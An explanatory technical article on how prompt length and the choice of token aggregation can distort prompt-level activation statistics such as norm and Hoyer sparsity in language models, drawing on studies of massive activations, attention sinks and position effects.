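# Prompt length and token aggregation as confounds in prompt-level activation statistics

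## What a prompt-level activation statistic measures, and how prompt length can distort it

A prompt-level activation statistic is a single number, such as an average magnitude or a sparsity score, that summarizes a language model's internal values (its activations) over a whole prompt. Researchers compare this number between groups of prompts to find out whether the model processes them differently. For example, they might compare hard questions with easy ones, or the same questions with and without an instruction in front of them. But many of these statistics also depend on how many tokens the prompt has. If the groups differ in length, the statistic can differ between them even when the model treats both the same way.

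### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every prompt. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state.

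Part of each update comes from attention, which mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector. In decoder-only models, the usual design for generating text, attention uses only the current token and earlier ones, so a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the tokens after it.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 28 layers, so it produces 560 hidden states for a 20-token prompt and 2,240 for an 80-token prompt. A prompt-level statistic reduces each prompt's hidden states to one number.

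### Measures of a single vector

A hidden state with four coordinates might be the vector (3, 4, 0, 0). Its norm, or Euclidean length, is √(9 + 16) = 5. The norm measures only magnitude. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) also have norm 5, although the first is concentrated in one coordinate and the second is spread evenly across all four.

Sparsity is the property that separates those two vectors, and there are several ways to score it. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, wanted a score of 0 for a vector whose coordinates all have the same size and a score of 1 for a vector with only one nonzero coordinate. He built it from the ratio of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) to the L2 norm (another name for the Euclidean norm):

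Hoyer sparsity = (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of coordinates. For (3, 4, 0, 0) the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5, so the score is (2 − 1.4) / (2 − 1) = 0.6.

Top-k energy is the share of a vector's squared norm in the largest k percent of its coordinates by magnitude. If a vector has four coordinates, a squared norm of 25 and a largest coordinate of magnitude 4, then k = 25 counts only that coordinate, and the score is 16/25 = 0.64. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses top-k energy as its main measure, with k set to 5 or 10. A vector whose coordinates all have equal magnitude scores k percent rather than zero, so scores for different k are not comparable.

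Effective rank starts from the same energy shares, 0.36 and 0.64 in the example. Take the entropy of the shares and exponentiate it, and the result is 1.92, roughly the number of coordinates in use. Jin and colleagues divide this by d, which gives 0.48. The scale runs the other way from Hoyer sparsity, since a low effective rank means a sparse vector. (The same name often refers to a property of a whole matrix. Here it belongs to one vector.)

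The simplest measure is the number of active units, or nonzero coordinates, which is two for the example vector. *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) describes this count as the traditional measure of sparseness.

| Measure | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (30, 40, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
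| Top-25% energy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Effective rank (divided by d) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Active units | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Multiplying the vector by ten changes the norm but none of the sparsity measures in the table. This independence from magnitude is useful, but the count of active units loses it in practice. As Jin and colleagues point out, floating-point activations are rarely exactly zero, so counting every nonzero value would include nearly all the coordinates for nearly every token. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold, and a fixed threshold makes the count depend on magnitude. With a threshold of 1, (3, 4, 0, 0) has two active units, while (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) has none.

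Jin and colleagues also report the average absolute value of the coordinates, reading a lower value as a sparser state. This measure depends on scale too. It is 1.75 for (3, 4, 0, 0) and 17.5 for the vector ten times as large. They acknowledge this and use the measure only to compare states within one model, layer and token position, where norms are broadly similar. Prompts of different lengths do not obviously meet that condition.

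Hoyer sparsity has a mild weakness of its own. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria that a sparsity measure might satisfy, and found that only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of income inequality, met all six. Hoyer sparsity failed one, invariance under cloning. If you append a copy of (3, 4, 0, 0) to itself, the Hoyer score drops from 0.6 to about 0.46, while the Gini index does not change. This matters for comparing models whose hidden states differ in width. Within one model the width d is fixed, and the Hoyer score then satisfies all the criteria too.

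### Three choices behind one number

Each of these measures takes one vector, but a prompt has one for every token at every layer. To get a single number for the prompt, a researcher has to decide which tokens to include, what to compute, and how to combine the tokens.

The set of tokens may or may not include the BOS token, the fixed text that a chat format wraps around the user's words, and any instruction the experimenter added. Choosing what to compute means choosing both a measure and a layer. The choice of layer can affect the result, including its sign. Jin and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Top-10% energy correlated with problem difficulty at +0.27 in the last layer and at −0.09 in layer 8.

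Token aggregation, or pooling, is the rule for combining the tokens' values. The common rules are to take the mean, take the maximum, or keep only the last token's value.

A prompt-level mean can be computed by scoring each token and averaging the scores, or by averaging the token vectors and scoring the result. The two methods can give different values. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, with hidden states (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4). Each has norm 5 and Hoyer sparsity 0.6, so the averages of the token scores are also 5 and 0.6. The averaged vector is (1.5, 2, 1.5, 2), which has norm 3.54 and Hoyer sparsity 0.02. It is almost fully dense because the two tokens have their nonzero entries in different positions.

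The sparsity of the averaged vector can also be higher than the average of the tokens' sparsities. If the second token is (−3, 4, 0, 0), the 3 and the −3 cancel, the averaged vector is (0, 4, 0, 0), and its Hoyer sparsity is 1. The norm of the averaged vector, by contrast, can never exceed the average of the norms, and it equals that average only when all the vectors point the same way.

A single paper can contain both versions. In *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, Zhang, Li and Li (2026) put short prefixes in front of questions, such as a tag naming the subject or the sentence "You are a Math Expert.", and measured the change in Hoyer sparsity in three models. In their description of the method, they pool the token vectors first and score the pooled vector. In their formal definition, in the appendix, they score every prompt token and average the scores. These are two different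 statistics with the same name, and a reader needs to know which one produced the result to understand how prompt length affects it.

### How length becomes a confound

A confound is a variable that differs between the groups along with the condition of interest and also affects the outcome. When prompt length is a confound, the condition affects the statistic both through the model's processing of the content, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and through prompt length. The difference between the group averages combines these two effects, and a researcher can't separate them using that difference alone.

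The diagram should also include an arrow from length to processing, because a model may handle a long document differently from a paragraph. A length artifact is only the part of the difference that comes from the token count itself, not from how the model processes the content.

Strictly speaking, a confounder is a common cause of the condition and the outcome, while a mediator is a variable through which the condition affects the outcome. Length can distort a comparison through either kind of relationship. If a researcher draws easy and hard questions from two different datasets, the choice of dataset determines both the label and the typical length. If a researcher edits a prompt to create the condition, the edit changes the length. Both distort the raw comparison in the same way.

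It matters more whether the length is incidental to the condition or part of it. A reasonable test is whether someone could write a prompt that still belongs to the condition but has the other group's length.

One experiment by Jin and colleagues passes this test easily, so its length difference is an accident. They asked a model what color mangoes are on the inside, after a context that was related, irrelevant, counterfactual or random. The first three contexts were six-word sentences, such as "On the inside, bananas are white." The random context was a single word, "Promotion", although six random words would have been just as random. Top-5% energy was 0.57, 0.58 and 0.60 for the sentences and 0.76 for the single word, so the only context with clearly different sparsity was also the only one with a different length. Jin and colleagues attribute the jump to the random input being further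 from what the model saw in training. That may be right, but the difference in length could also explain it.

In their long-context experiment, by contrast, context length is the condition being studied. The same kind of question follows a background text of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. Length can't be matched across these conditions, and removing its effect would remove the thing under study. It makes more sense to ask the narrower question of how much of the change comes from the model having more material to deal with, and how much would appear with any text of that length.

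Many conditions fall in between. Jin and colleagues also made multiple-choice questions harder by raising the number of answer options from 10 to 15 and then to 20. They describe this as a controlled manipulation because the question stays the same, but the added options make the prompt longer. An experimenter could hold the token count steady by using shorter options, but then the options would differ in more than their number.

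Every prefix lengthens the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues added a placebo tag, a meaningless string in the same format as the real tags and of comparable length. They report that it left Hoyer sparsity almost unchanged. This is good evidence that length does not distort the results for the tags, but weaker evidence for the expert instruction, which for math questions is two full sentences and longer than any tag.

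The changes these studies look for can also be small. Zhang and colleagues' prefixes typically lowered Hoyer sparsity, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.005 to 0.015 in the early and middle layers. A length artifact of 0.01 could produce or hide an effect of that size.

### A running example

In a simplified example, group A consists of 20-token prompts and group B of 80-token prompts. A researcher suspects that the model processes group B differently and compares the norms of the hidden states at one middle layer. In both groups, the first token's hidden state has norm 600 and every later token's has norm 42.

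| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per prompt | 20 | 80 |
| Norm of the first token | 600 | 600 |
| Norm of every later token | 42 | 42 |

The two groups have the same norm at every position they share, 600 at the first and 42 from the second to the twentieth. Group B then continues at 42 for another 60 tokens. These norms give no evidence that the model processes the two groups differently. Any difference between their prompt-level norms is therefore a length artifact, and its size depends only on the aggregation rule.

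The rounded figures follow measurements on Llama-3.2-3B by Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*. Across eight prompts, they found a first-token norm of 593 to 595 at the four middle layers they sampled. This was around 14 times the typical norm of later tokens, which implies a typical later-token norm of about 42. The first-token norm did not vary between prompts because the first token has nothing before it to attend to. Its hidden state depends only on which token it is, and in this model it is always the same BOS token. This is why the example gives both groups the same first-token norm of 600.

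The numbers in the example come from a range of layers in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. In that model, the first-token norm is about 20 after the lowest layer and falls back to 248 after the last. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, Ruscio and colleagues measured a first-token norm of about 265, again about 14 times the norm of later tokens. A later-token norm of 42, which is ordinary in Llama, would therefore be high in Mistral. The example's main simplification is to give every later token a norm of 42. Actual norms vary from token to token and may also drift with position.

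## Measuring how norm and sparsity change with token position

A position profile is the typical value of a statistic at each token position, for a given model and layer. The running example assumes a simple profile, with a norm of 600 at the first token and 42 at every later one. A researcher who measures the profile before comparing any groups can see how large a difference position alone could produce.

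### Making a position profile

The measurement needs a reference corpus of ordinary texts unrelated to the groups under study. The texts should go through the same tokenizer and chat format as the real prompts, because these determine which tokens come first. For every text, the researcher records the norm and the chosen sparsity score at each position and layer, then plots their typical value and spread against position.

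The researcher should use texts at least as long as the longest prompt in the study and cut them all to the same length. In a corpus of mixed lengths, the late positions come only from the long texts, so the profile can change with position just because long texts differ in kind from short ones. Documents also often begin with titles and names, which can make the early positions look unusual because of their content. Starting each text at a random point in its document avoids this.

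Plotting the median as well as the mean helps identify positions with occasional outliers. If one text in a hundred has a token with norm 600 at position 12 and the others have tokens with norm 42 there, the mean at that position is 47.6, while the median is still 42.

The spread across prompts at a given position shows how much that position can help distinguish them. When a model's input always starts with a BOS token, the first token's norm is the same for every prompt, so it can't be used to separate two groups.

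### Why the first token has such a large norm

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the first token's norm through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The process starts with attention, which each layer computes in several parallel heads. A head computes a raw score for every token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses the weights to average vectors computed from those tokens.

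The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and it averages over no other tokens. Its attention output is the same linear function of its own vector in every prompt.

The second half of each layer is a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In one or two early layers, this block responds very strongly to one particular direction. For a handful of coordinates, its output is roughly

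output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalized vector, s is the direction, and λ is a large constant for that coordinate. Because of the square, doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. The fixed attention step in the early layers turns the first token's vector toward s. Most other tokens have almost no component along s, so the block barely amplifies them.

A massive activation is an extremely large coordinate value found at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. When they gave LLaMA2-7B short sentences, they found at most four such values among about 40,000. The largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2.

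The residual stream then preserves these values, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The first token's norm therefore stays almost flat until layers near the end add large values of the opposite sign. Ruscio and colleagues measured the norm at several depths, and their figures for Llama-3.2-3B show the rise, the plateau and the fall:

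| First-token norm after | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before any layer) | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| Layer 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Layer 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| Layer 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| Layer 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last layer | 248.0 | 325.8 |

In Mistral, the norm rises at the last layer instead of falling, so a profile from one layer is a poor predictor of the profile at another.

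The large norm also helps explain why the first token becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Before attention, these models normalize each vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. When a few coordinates are enormous, the division leaves the others close to zero. The normalized first token is then nearly the same vector in every prompt, and many heads learn to give it a high score. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head can put weight on the first token when no other token is relevant.

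Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations carry information about the text. They replaced the four values in LLaMA2-7B with their averages over 100 sequences, and mean accuracy on a set of standard tasks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting the same values to zero lowered accuracy to 36.75%. Accuracy therefore depends on these values but not on how they vary between texts, which is a good reason to leave the first token out of a prompt-level statistic. Removing the token from the prompt itself, however, changes the model's computation.

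### Models that start without a BOS token

The mechanism depends on a token being first, so it should work for almost any token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this by placing each token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, and the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions at the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data.

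Qwen models have no BOS token, so their first token is whatever the prompt begins with. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this token's activation vector through Qwen3-4B on inputs from different tasks. Its norm was ordinary until layer 7, then jumped and stayed stable through the middle layers. After the jump, the vectors from different inputs pointed in nearly the same direction.

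The vectors are not completely identical, however. Ruscio and colleagues varied the first token of 300 otherwise identical prompts to Qwen-2.5-3B. For heads that attend strongly to the first token, they summarized each head's output at a later position as one number. In two of these heads, the choice of first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance in that number. If all the prompts in one group begin with "What" and all those in the other begin with "You", the groups can differ at later positions for this reason alone. A chat format that opens every prompt with the same marker removes the problem.

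The evidence conflicts on what happens when a model trained with a BOS token doesn't get one. Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token in Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token and found that the attention sink almost disappeared. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the token from the same model and measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. The share fell from 90% to 79% over all layers, but only from 91.5% to 90.9% excluding the first two, so the model had rebuilt its sink almost completely by the third layer.

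Peng and colleagues' result is more convincing for Llama because they found the same recovery in all three Llama models they tested. The result is also consistent with the vocabulary test, in which 99.8% of Llama 3 8B's tokens developed massive activations at the first position.

The two studies agree more closely on Mistral-7B, which behaves differently. Without the BOS token, Peng and colleagues' share fell from 87% to 2% and did not recover in deeper layers. They attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which limits how much preceding text each token can attend to. During training, later tokens often couldn't attend to the first position, so the model came to rely on the BOS token itself. Adding the BOS token to one group of Mistral prompts but not the other would therefore create a difference unrelated to content.

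### Outliers at punctuation and common words

Some models also have massive activations at later tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three types:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

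Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the delimiters by the same mechanism. In the early layers, several heads at a period or newline put most of their attention on that token itself, whatever came before it. Its vector therefore hardly mixes with any others, much like the first token's, so the same fixed step can turn it toward the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

These outliers occur at different positions in different texts. The first period might be the eighth token in one text and the thirtieth in another, so averaging by position turns the outliers into a low bump with a large spread. The researcher should separately list the tokens whose norm is far above the median for their position.

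Formatting also affects the number of outlier tokens. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, a question that ends in a question mark may have one outlier token, while the same question after an instruction with a period may have two. Longer prompts are more likely to contain such a token. In Mixtral-8x7B, though, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the outliers fell mostly in the early part of 4,096-token inputs, so their number doesn't grow in proportion to length.

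### What this does to sparsity

A vector with a few enormous coordinates is very sparse by any of the usual scores. In LLaMA2-13B, where a hidden state has 5,120 coordinates, Sun, Chen and colleagues found two massive activations at the first token, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781. The median magnitude in that layer was 0.4. Suppose the first token's other coordinates follow a normal distribution with that median:

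| | With the two massive activations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.97 | about 0.2 |
| Top-10% energy | above 0.99 | 0.44 |

The second column roughly represents an ordinary later token. Real tokens have some moderately large coordinates, so they would probably score higher. The first token is still close to the top of both scales, and the gap is many times larger than the changes in Hoyer sparsity Zhang and colleagues observed with their prefixes.

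Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. About 16 to 32 coordinates of the BOS token differed clearly from their values at other positions. The rest were closer to zero than at other positions, which makes the vector even sparser.

Shi and colleagues used a different score, the sum of the squared energy shares. A higher score means a more concentrated vector. For the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), the score is 0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54. They applied it inside the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B and found that the gap between the first token's score and the average score of the other tokens was largest in layer 7, where the massive activations appear.

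These comparisons all set the first token against the rest, so they don't show whether sparsity drifts between later positions, such as token 20 and token 80. They also provide little evidence about two other common objects of study, the activations of individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features out of many thousands. A profile for hidden states doesn't carry over to neurons or features, so a researcher who scores either needs to measure its profile directly.

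### Why later positions can differ too

Position affects attention even after the first token. Softmax computes the weight that the token at position i puts on an earlier token j as

weight = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens)

This sum has i + 1 terms when positions are counted from 0. If all the scores are equal, each visible token gets a weight of 1/2 at the second position, 1/20 at the twentieth and 1/80 at the eightieth. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which makes the scores depend on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. The weights still depend on absolute position because the number of terms does.

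This can change norms as well, because a head's output is an average. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and a later token averages over more of them. Peng and colleagues model the effect by giving all the vectors a length of 1 and the same cosine similarity α to a common direction. The expected squared norm of the average is then

α² + (1 − α²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)

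For the first token, the sum of squared weights is 1, and so is the norm. With equal weights on n tokens, the sum is 1/n. If α is 0.5, the norm is about 0.66 for 4 tokens, 0.54 for 20 and 0.51 for 80. It cannot fall below 0.5, because averaging does not shrink the shared direction. Real attention weights are far from equal. In a layer with a strong attention sink, the first token contributes much of the softmax denominator at every position, so extra tokens change the weights less.

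Peng and colleagues also measured the norm of the attention output in the first layer of three Llama models, without a BOS token:

| Token position (from 0) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

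The norm of one layer's attention output, before it joins the residual stream, falls at every step, as the model predicts. At least three-quarters of the fall happens by position 8. This shows that a gradual position effect exists, but not how large it is in a middle-layer hidden state.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how attention scores depend on position over a longer range. They first predicted each score from the distance between the two tokens, fitting a separate value for each distance. Then they added the absolute positions as predictors and recorded how much more of the variance this explained. They call this extra share leakage because rotary encoding should convey only relative distance.

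| Position of the attending token | 0–4 | 5–11 | 12–24 | 25–49 | 50–99 | 200–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The leakage is concentrated in the first 5 tokens and small after about 25. In a Llama model, it was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so it doesn't come from the way documents begin. These are measurements of attention, so they don't show that norms or sparsity also settle after 25 tokens.

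To find the source of the leakage, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Every token then sums over the same number of terms. Leakage in the first 5 positions fell by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral, and they attribute these shares of the leakage to the changing denominator. This attribution is less certain than the profile itself, because removing the mask changes all the hidden states in a model that was never trained without it. The denominator is also applied only after the raw scores are computed, so it can affect them only through the hidden states from earlier layers.

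These measurements all cover short ranges. Peng and colleagues report norms up to position 64 and Ruscio and colleagues report a leakage profile up to position 255, while the long-context experiment by Jin and colleagues went up to 64,000 tokens. A profile that is flat over the first few hundred positions may not stay flat over thousands.

### Norms in prompts and in generated text

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms in seven models on ten corpora, ranging from news and stories to code. They were studying how to steer a model by changing its hidden states, and wanted to know what a state's direction and norm each contribute.

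They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are their averages over the corpora, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
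| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |

The values in the middle column are much larger because they pool positions with very different typical norms. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the variation in the Llama and Qwen models, measured separately at each position, leveled off after the first few tokens.

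In the running example, the only variation is between the first token and the rest, yet the pooled coefficient of variation is 174% for the 20-token prompts and 127% for the 80-token prompts. A single token can therefore cause a large pooled spread, and the size of that spread depends on prompt length. Both are reasons to measure the spread separately at each position.

The same arithmetic suggests that Qwen's first token stands out far more than Llama's. If the first token were the only outlier, its norm would have to be more than 90 times that of the later tokens to produce a coefficient of 479%. Ruscio and colleagues' ratio of 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

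For most of the instruction-tuned models, the typical norm of generated tokens was nearly constant across positions. Generated tokens come after the prompt, so they never occupy the first position. A statistic computed on the model's answer therefore depends less on position than one computed on the prompt. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the norms of generated tokens varied by 90%.

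Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the norm can be used to predict content. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to separate positive from negative examples of truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the SST-2 sentiment dataset, a probe on the full hidden state was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a probe on the same vector scaled to length 1 and 53.4% for a probe on the norm alone. Across all seven models and four datasets, the norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%.

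For these concepts, then, almost all the information is in the direction of the hidden state. The norm could still differ under other conditions, such as the difficulty of a question. But given this result, a large norm difference between two groups is somewhat surprising, and worth checking for a length artifact before interpreting it as a change in processing.

### Differences between architectures and training runs

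Gemma-2 is the clearest exception in the table. The norm of its last prompt token varied by 53% on average, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. Its variation was smallest on PubMedQA (17%) and largest on arXiv papers (88%). Aparin and Gaintseva think the main reason is that Gemma normalizes both the input and the output of each block, while Llama and Qwen normalize only the input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the effect of normalization directly by training 7-billion-parameter models that differed in this one respect. They recorded the largest activation and the sink ratio, a measure of how common attention sinks are:

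| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Block input only (the standard design) | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Block input and output | 520 | 44.7% |
| Block output, and queries and keys inside attention | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh (limits each coordinate separately) | 153 | 61.0% |

Every alternative greatly reduced the massive activations without removing the sinks. Researchers therefore have to measure the first token's norm directly, because they can't infer a large norm from a strong sink in an attention map.

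Training choices also affect the largest activation. With the standard design, turning off weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) raised it from 3,818 to 12,275, and doubling the training data lowered it to 1,848. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have quite different position profiles.

Gated attention, a newer design, reduces both sinks and massive activations. It multiplies each attention output by learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so a head can contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to the first token. In Qiu and colleagues' original results on a 15-billion-parameter model, gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94 (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token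 Context?*). A version with one gate value shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token.

Rizwan and colleagues didn't reproduce the effect in their own gated model, which had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates based on the current hidden state practically eliminated massive activations. Peng and colleagues trained gated models with about 1.5 billion parameters, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of heads had a first-token sink, versus 54% without gating.

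Gating may also affect how varied the tokens of a prompt are. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared attention outputs before and after the gate in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, and found a higher effective rank after the gate. The paper used the matrix version of effective rank, which is computed across all the tokens of a text, so the result doesn't show whether any single token's vector became less sparse.

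Some models, such as Qwen3-Next, already use the gated design. In these models the first token may hardly stand out, so the gradual changes at later positions would make up more of the profile.

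## Averaging over tokens, and why longer prompts shift the average

A prompt's mean depends on its length whenever the position profile isn't flat, because a longer prompt adds positions with different typical values. Averaging the token vectors before scoring them adds a second length effect. The parts of the vectors that differ between tokens partly cancel, and they cancel more completely in longer prompts.

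### The average of token scores

Let s(t) be the value of the position profile at position t. If a researcher scores every token in a prompt of n tokens and averages the scores, the expected result is the mean of the profile over the first n positions:

expected average = (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)) / n

The formula holds even if the tokens aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But it assumes that short and long prompts follow the same profile, which is a reasonable starting point in a decoder-only model because later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones.

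Adding one more token to an n-token prompt changes the expected average by (s(n+1) − current average) / (n + 1), where s(n+1) is the typical value at position n + 1. The average falls as long as each new position has a lower typical value than the average so far.

In the running example, the 20-token prompts have an average norm of (600 + 19 × 42) / 20 = 69.9. The 80-token prompts have an average norm of (600 + 79 × 42) / 80 = 49.0, which is 30% lower with no change in processing. For a prompt of n tokens, the average is 42 + 558/n, where 558 is the difference between the first token's norm and that of each other token.

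Sparsity behaves the same way. The last column below uses a Hoyer sparsity of 0.97 for the first token and 0.2 for every later token, roughly what the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B imply.

| Tokens in the prompt | Average norm | Average Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8 | 0.277 |
| 20 | 69.9 | 0.239 |
| 40 | 56.0 | 0.219 |
| 80 | 49.0 | 0.210 |
| 160 | 45.5 | 0.205 |

Most of the change in the average happens at short prompt lengths, so a small edit to a short prompt can shift it more than a large edit to a long one. Putting a five-token prefix in front of a 20-token question lowers the average Hoyer sparsity by 0.008, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues reported for their prefixes. But their placebo tag result counts against length as the explanation for their other tags' results.

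Leaving out the first token gives both groups in the running example an average of 42, because the norms are constant after the first position. If the later norms rose by only 0.05 per position, the averages without the first token would still differ by 1.5, or more than 3%.

Length also changes how much the average varies between prompts. Suppose the norms of later tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation of a prompt's average is then about 1.1 for 20 tokens and 0.6 for 80. If a researcher counts the prompts whose average falls outside some range, the group with shorter prompts can have more of them even when both groups have the same mean.

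### The norm of the averaged vector

The simplest model of how token vectors combine when averaged treats each token's hidden state as a shared mean μ plus a noise vector that differs from token to token and has mean zero. Here "noise" includes everything specific to a token, such as its meaning. The average of n hidden states is then μ plus the average of n noise vectors.

The squared norm of this average has three parts:

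- The squared norm of μ, which doesn't depend on n.
- A cross term between μ and the noise, which has an expected value of zero.
- The squared norm of the averaged noise. If the noise vectors are independent, the products between different tokens have an expected value of zero. Only the n products of each noise vector with itself remain, and averaging divides their sum by n². If E is the expected squared norm of one noise vector, this part is E/n.

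Adding the parts gives

expected squared norm = |μ|² + E/n = |μ|² (1 + ρ/n)

where ρ = E/|μ|² is the ratio of noise energy to shared energy. As in Peng and colleagues' model of attention outputs, the norm falls toward a floor set by the shared direction, here |μ|.

Mitra and Kumar (2026) simulated vectors of this kind in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. The vectors had 4,096 coordinates, a shared mean of norm 10 and noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, so ρ was 4,096/100, or about 41. At that value, the norm of the averaged vector is 1.75|μ| for 20 tokens and 1.23|μ| for 80, a fall of 30%. This matches the fall in the running example only by coincidence.

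Real models can have very different values of ρ. In this model, the cosine similarity between two single tokens is 1/(1 + ρ), so high anisotropy means a low ρ:

| Cosine between two tokens | ρ | Norm at 20 tokens | Norm at 80 tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 41 | 1.75\|μ\| | 1.23\|μ\| | 30% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.20\|μ\| | 1.05\|μ\| | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02\|μ\| | 1.01\|μ\| | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00\|μ\| | 1.00\|μ\| | under 0.1% |

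The last row is plausible. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the average cosine similarity between any two words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1. At that layer, cancelling noise would hardly change the norm of the averaged vector.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used word2vec, an older type of word vector. They averaged the vectors of the words in each Wikipedia sentence and trained a classifier to predict sentence length from the average. The classifier chose among eight length ranges between 5 and 70 words. Its accuracy was 45% to 65%, depending on the number of dimensions, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range.

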